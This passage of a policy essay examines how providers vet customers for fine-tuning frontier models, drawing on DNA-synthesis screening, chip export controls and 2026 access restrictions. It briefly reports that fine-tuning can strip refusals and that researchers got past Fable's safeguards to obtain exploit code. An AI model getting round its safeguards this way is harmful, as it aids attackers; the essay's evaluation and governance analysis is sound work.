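The best model correctly decided whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, and the humans did so 89.0% of the time. Each customer went through four checks. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 10% would give about a third of customers at least one wrong result (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). Some errors would be harmless, but a provider that rejected anyone who received even one warning would turn away many honest people.

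All of those profiles belonged to real scientists who weren't trying to deceive anyone. In a small extra test with a fabricated customer, the AI systems detected most of the warning signs, but eight of the ten set-ups accepted a fake institution whose name and web address resembled those of a real company. They found accurate information about the real company and treated it as evidence that the fake one was legitimate. A developer that automated its access decisions would have to guard against the same mistake.

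Human judgement is also inconsistent. Suppliers don't agree on what they are looking for, so the same buyer with the same purpose could pass at one company and fail at another. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* found no consensus in 2024 on whether a scientist needs related publications, or whether company registration is enough for a start-up. According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, US guidance left each supplier to write its own criteria, which leads to inconsistent decisions.

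Even an expert may not know enough to judge an order. Carter and colleagues describe a workshop in which a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering had to assess orders involving several unrelated organisms. He left with more sympathy for the people who screen orders every day. A fine-tuning reviewer would face a wider range of customers, from poison-control centres to penetration-testing firms.

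### What carries over to fine-tuning

| | AI chips | Synthetic DNA | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a closer look | The chip's performance, its destination and red flags | A match with a sequence of concern | Each provider decides |
| Evidence of purpose | End-user statement, power supply | Publications, grants, biosafety approval | Training data, grader, later use |
| What the seller sees after the sale | Little without an inspection | Little | Every request, though it may keep no record |

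Screening both a DNA order and its buyer is like checking both the training data and the customer for fine-tuning. In both fields, each check helps to interpret the other. For example, a sequence from a dangerous virus raises little concern when the order comes from a laboratory that has published on that virus for ten years.

A DNA supplier has a list of dangerous sequences, so it can let most orders through quickly and spend £73 on the few that match. The list is imperfect, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools could make such lists obsolete by helping people design sequences that don't match. But a fine-tuning provider has no comparable list. Even ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that investigated only customers with alarming data would miss part of the danger.

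BIS bases its export licence requirement for chips on how powerful they are, so it can require a licence without knowing what a chip will compute. A provider could likewise review a customer's purpose whenever the base model is capable enough to give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, even if the data looks innocent. Jobs on weaker models could require only an identity check and automated tests. This would put more honest customers through review than a good list would, but no such list exists.

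### A licence, a statement or a sponsor?

If a vaccine company with 30 employees wants to train a very capable model on its laboratory notes, the provider could ask it for a licence, a fuller statement of purpose or an institutional sponsor.

Licensing would move the decision from the seller to a public body, which has no sales target. Lying to a public body can be a crime, while a false answer on a provider's form is usually only a breach of contract. A licence could name the base model, the data, the permitted users and an end date. The provider could enforce most of those terms itself, which a chip exporter can't do after shipping the servers.

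The licence would still depend on the company telling the truth about why it wanted the model. Licensing would also be slow, and BIS and NIST already have more work than their budgets comfortably allow. It makes sense for the few cases in which one mistake could be catastrophic, but very little sense for low-risk uses such as a chatbot that books appointments.

A purpose statement is easy to write and often of very little use on its own. DNA suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often write only "research purposes". The provider could learn much more by asking specific questions, such as who will use the model, where the data came from, and what a typical request and a good answer would look like. The vaccine company could answer these in an hour, and the provider could then compare its answers with the uploaded file and, later, with actual use. A liar can answer specific questions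 too, but then has to prepare data and use the model in ways that fit those answers.

An institutional sponsor is someone with authority who knows the project and vouches for it. In biology this is often a biosafety officer, who oversees the handling of dangerous material. Under guidance that Carter and colleagues helped develop, a DNA supplier need not assess the planned use itself if an officer has reviewed and approved the work. The officer works on site and can look at the experiment in person, which no reviewer at OpenAI or Microsoft can do.

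A sponsoring university also has a strong reason to supervise its staff, because under the new US policy one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A fine-tuning provider could create a similar incentive by suspending every project at an institution after a serious breach, but that would also stop uninvolved projects.

Even a sponsor's detailed approval doesn't list every person on a project or every sequence they might order, and an approval for fine-tuning probably wouldn't list every question that staff might ask the model. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Carter and colleagues learned this when an early draft of their form required one, and they now accept other evidence, such as legal registration together with proof of safety training. Most companies that fine-tune models have no counterpart to a biosafety officer. A head of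 security might act as sponsor at a penetration-testing firm, but in a three-person company the sponsor and the applicant could be the same person.

For the vaccine company, the provider should start with the specific statement, because it can check this against evidence it already holds. A sponsor would help most if the company worked with dangerous pathogens and someone independent of the project already oversaw that work. The provider should phone that person using a number it found independently, because a company could fake a biosafety officer, just as it could fake a data centre for an inspector.

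## Who is shut out by trusted-customer tiers?

Applicants are least likely to be approved when they lack evidence a reviewer can easily check, such as a registered organisation, an existing contract or a well-known sponsor. Many of these applicants are honest, but no frontier developer publishes how many it turns away. Governments can exclude people too. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one, and it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Some remedies for unfair exclusion would not reduce safety, but others would let in a few more bad customers.

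### The objection to a private gatekeeper

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which people use a model through a controlled interface instead of receiving a copy. Shevlane favours it but acknowledges the criticism that it centralises power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in their own decisions and don't have to account for them. This power matters more with fine-tuning because the developer also decides who may build on its model. A legal-software start-up that can't fine-tune the best model may lose its market to a competitor with access.

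Shevlane doubts that releasing models openly would spread power more evenly. Open release gives everyone the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. It may also help people who already have power, since employees can't put their boss under AI surveillance the way their boss can with them. These are good arguments against publishing every model, but a firm that the developer has turned away still can't use the model and has no say in how others use it. Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set the standards for who gets what kind of access.

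Developers disagree about how selective to be. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its cyber programme, while Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios. By November OpenAI was limiting GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of customers.

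### Who loses

| Group | Published limit or known event | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Microsoft refers applicants for GPT-5 tuning to account teams, which mainly serve larger clients | How many firms it turns away |
| Applicants outside the US | OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to US companies from April to September 2026 | Whether future models will follow the same order |
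| Universities | OpenAI accepts them for biology research, but the June nationality limit covered foreign students and staff | How often universities apply and fail |
| Independent safety researchers | OpenAI's biology form requires an affiliation | Whether a sponsor would be enough |
| Competitors | No public record of a refusal under a trusted-access programme | Whether any have applied |
| People without the required documents | OpenAI asks for an original physical ID and rejects digital ones | How many people fail for this reason |

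Applying also takes a larger share of a small firm's time. If an application takes 40 hours, it uses a third of a three-person company's working week, but a negligible share at a company with 3,000 staff. Size isn't always a barrier, since OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier accepts individuals. But OpenAI allows only one verification per person, so a consultant who handles the technical work for two start-ups can verify only one of them.

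Most of these limits have little to do with the danger an applicant poses. Providers often impose them to avoid the cost of assessing each applicant's risk, much as some banks drop whole groups of customers.

### How the government barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models.

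Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

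Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials were already nervous about Anthropic's warnings that Mythos could find flaws for attackers to use. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington that he "had created a cyber weapon".

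Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but some outsiders agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis.

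Stamos also organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that defenders need strong models to fix software flaws before attackers find them, and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. Defense One (2026) reported that they asked for AI rules made through a democratic process and for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems.

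Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, noted that most defenders would still lack Mythos even if the government gave way, because Anthropic had reserved it for Glasswing members, SC Media reported. Glasswing had about 200 members. Korman's point weakens the claim that the government alone was keeping the best tools from defenders, though it doesn't justify the order.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its international partners.

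### How OpenAI's first 20 customers were chosen

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the new models to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Press accounts describe a larger government role. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. Techopedia reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the models publicly without prior approval.

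The officials were again worried about hacking. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and fell below the company's critical threshold for cyber risk. But it conceded that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

OpenAI complied with the government's limits on access but objected to them. It wrote that government-controlled access should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, defenders and foreign partners who need them. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the surest route to a wide release within weeks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized officials for deciding access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic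 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given the "green light", and a White House official who denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." If the official was right, a rejected customer had no government decision to appeal, although only about 20 companies had the model before its public release.

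### What a sudden ban would do to a tuned model

Both cases concerned the use of finished models, but customers who fine-tune have more to lose from such an order. Suppose a translation company in Toronto has built its product on Fable using only prompts. It can probably move to another model in days or weeks. If it had been able to fine-tune Fable, the tuned version would have gone offline with the original. The company would need to tune and test a different model, assuming it had kept its data and could find a seller that allowed tuning.

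A nationality limit would also affect approved American customers. A hospital in Boston might have permission to fine-tune a model but employ foreign doctors who were no longer allowed to use the tuned model. The hospital would have to exclude those doctors, seek an exception or stop using the model.

Better identity checks would make such orders less disruptive but easier to impose. Anthropic shut everyone out in June because it couldn't tell who was foreign. A provider that had recorded each user's passport could have cut off only the foreigners, and Americans would have had less reason to complain. Identity checks often don't establish nationality, since a driving licence normally doesn't show it. Providers that don't want to make such orders easier to impose could avoid collecting nationality unless the law requires it.

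### Why safety researchers need to fine-tune

When a model refuses a dangerous request, a researcher learns little about what it could do without its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning can remove the refusals and give a better estimate of the worst case. Researchers also need fine-tuning to learn how customers' own training changes a model. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers can tune, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud.

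Much of the public evidence on hosted fine-tuning exists because researchers, including Qi and colleagues and Egler and colleagues, could buy access like any other customer. Outsiders will no longer be able to repeat such work at OpenAI after it ends new training in January 2027. A university laboratory that wants to test whether GPT-5 loses its refusals as easily as the models already studied will need an invitation from Microsoft. With fewer customers tuning models, there will be less damage to study, but outsiders will find it harder to check the tuning that continues.

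Even a service open to everyone could be risky for researchers, because a researcher who trains away a model's refusals uploads much the same file as an attacker. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers may suspend researchers' accounts for this kind of testing, that few developers have an adequate appeals process, and that the threat of legal action may discourage research.

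Open models fill part of the gap. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets researchers fine-tune large open models without running the computers themselves. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* predicts that it will lead to more safety papers on big models. This matters because much of the research on how models work internally has used weak ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents shared infrastructure for studying open models in this way, sampled 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Open models have improved greatly since then, but an experiment on one still can't show whether Microsoft's checks would catch a dangerous version of GPT-5.

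### Structured access for researchers

Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, propose giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. For example, a researcher could use an account to fine-tune a model on their own data without receiving the weights. Shevlane suggests that the developer could vet each proposed change to a model. To study a model's internal workings, the researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it and return the results.

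Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators who test dangerous capabilities:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, with minimal information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on their own data, see some internal signals and get substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
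| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal activity, set their own training objective and get comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Outside evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. In a week, a team could hardly prepare data, train several versions of a model and investigate an odd result.

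Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator with this access could use a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and that a leaked data set could teach others how to remove safeguards. They recommend measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, confidentiality agreements and splitting sensitive duties between people. These measures wouldn't stop someone from memorising a dangerous answer, so the developer would still have to choose evaluators carefully.

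The three levels mainly help evaluators a developer has agreed to work with. They help much less if you are a doctoral student who wants to study a model already on sale, or a critic the developer would rather not invite. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than commercial customers get. It adds that governments could require developers to let outsiders study any model deployed at scale. Such a requirement would help independent research more than another voluntary programme, because the developer could not decline to take part.

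### When the applicant is a rival

A company that sells an AI coding assistant may want to fine-tune a model from a developer that also sells one. To pass a thorough check, the company would have to describe its project, name its staff and upload its training data. The developer would learn much about a competitor's plans and could then refuse access on safety grounds that nobody outside the developer could examine.

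A company acting alone is generally free under US antitrust law to choose its customers, with narrow exceptions that mostly concern monopolists. EU law puts more duties on a dominant company, which may have to supply a rival that can't compete without its product. Several developers sell strong models and open models are nearly as good, so a rejected rival would struggle to show that it depended on any one developer. That could change if one model became much better than the rest. Genuine safety concerns would help the developer's defence, provided it treated rivals the same way as similar customers that weren't rivals. No court appears to have considered this question for AI fine-tuning.

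The Fable affair shows how these interests can overlap. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* points out that Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, was Anthropic's largest investor and hosted its models. Amazon also sells its own Nova models, and its chief executive personally took the findings to three senior officials. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, and as an investor it stood to lose from the ban, but outsiders had no good way to judge its motives.

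A developer could reduce the problem by keeping its product teams away from rivals' applications for access. Having someone outside the company review them would be better still.

### Which remedies cost safety?

| Remedy | Whom it helps most | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | Universities, independent researchers, small firms | None, if the checks stay the same |
| Institutional sponsorship | Researchers and small firms without a track record | Small, if the provider verifies the sponsor |
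| Reasons for refusal | Anyone rejected over a fixable problem | Small, if they don't reveal how the provider detects fraud |
| Appeal | Honest applicants whom the provider misjudged | Some additional bad customers |
| Automated checks on published criteria | Small firms and foreign applicants | Potentially large for the most dangerous models |
| Decision by an outside body | Rivals and critical researchers | Depends on how well the body does its job |

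Subsidies are the easiest option to recommend. According to Mozilla, some developers already discount access for researchers. They could also pay for the vetting. Routine lookups are cheap, as the figures for DNA customers showed, and a company that sells frontier models could afford the fuller review that fine-tuning needs.

Sponsorship would let a university vouch for an independent researcher. It wouldn't help people without connections, though. A university that receives money from a developer may also hesitate to sponsor research that could embarrass it, so independent research organisations should be able to act as sponsors too. Sponsors could also confirm the identity of people who lack the usual identity documents, but this would weaken the check unless the sponsor had known the person for some time.

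Explaining a refusal lets an honest applicant fix the problem. A provider can safely say that it couldn't confirm a company's registration, but it shouldn't say that the applicant's network address matched a banned customer's, because a fraudster would change the address and try again. On 12 June, Anthropic was in the position of a rejected applicant because the letter it had gave no specifics. Once it had reviewed the Amazon report with the government, it could build a filter for the particular weakness the report described.

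Appeals let some malicious customers in. In the earlier example with invented figures, a provider wrongly rejected 500 honest applicants and correctly rejected 8 malicious ones, while 2 malicious ones got through. If every rejected applicant appeals, and a more careful review reverses 80% of the wrongful rejections and 10% of the correct ones, 400 more honest customers get access and the expected number of malicious customers rises from 2 to 2.8. That trade-off seems acceptable for most models. For the most dangerous models, the provider could require new evidence before hearing an appeal.

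Automated checks would treat a firm in Nairobi and one in New York alike, and neither would need a good relationship with an account manager. But a front company can use published criteria to prepare its application, and automated checks can accept a convincing fake, as the test with DNA customers showed. Automated checks are a sensible way to decide who may fine-tune weaker models. For stronger models, the provider could publish what applicants must show but keep its fraud detection methods secret and have a person make the final decision.

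GovAI suggests delegating decisions about acceptable uses to a trusted, neutral third party. Shevlane imagines a central service that would host models from many developers, with experts making standardised decisions about access. Such a body could judge a developer's rivals and critics more fairly than the developer can, and it could stop rejected customers from seeking out the least careful developer. But one mistaken approval might give a customer access to several models. If developers paid for the body, they could influence it. If a government ran it without clear rules, applicants could face unexplained decisions like those of June 2026.

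An outside body could be useful even if it started with only appeals, applications from competitors, and complaints from researchers who say a developer has excluded them unfairly. These cases would be relatively few, and they are the ones in which a developer's own judgement is hardest to trust. The developer should keep the power to suspend a customer immediately if it sees signs of serious misuse, and the outside body should review the decision afterwards.
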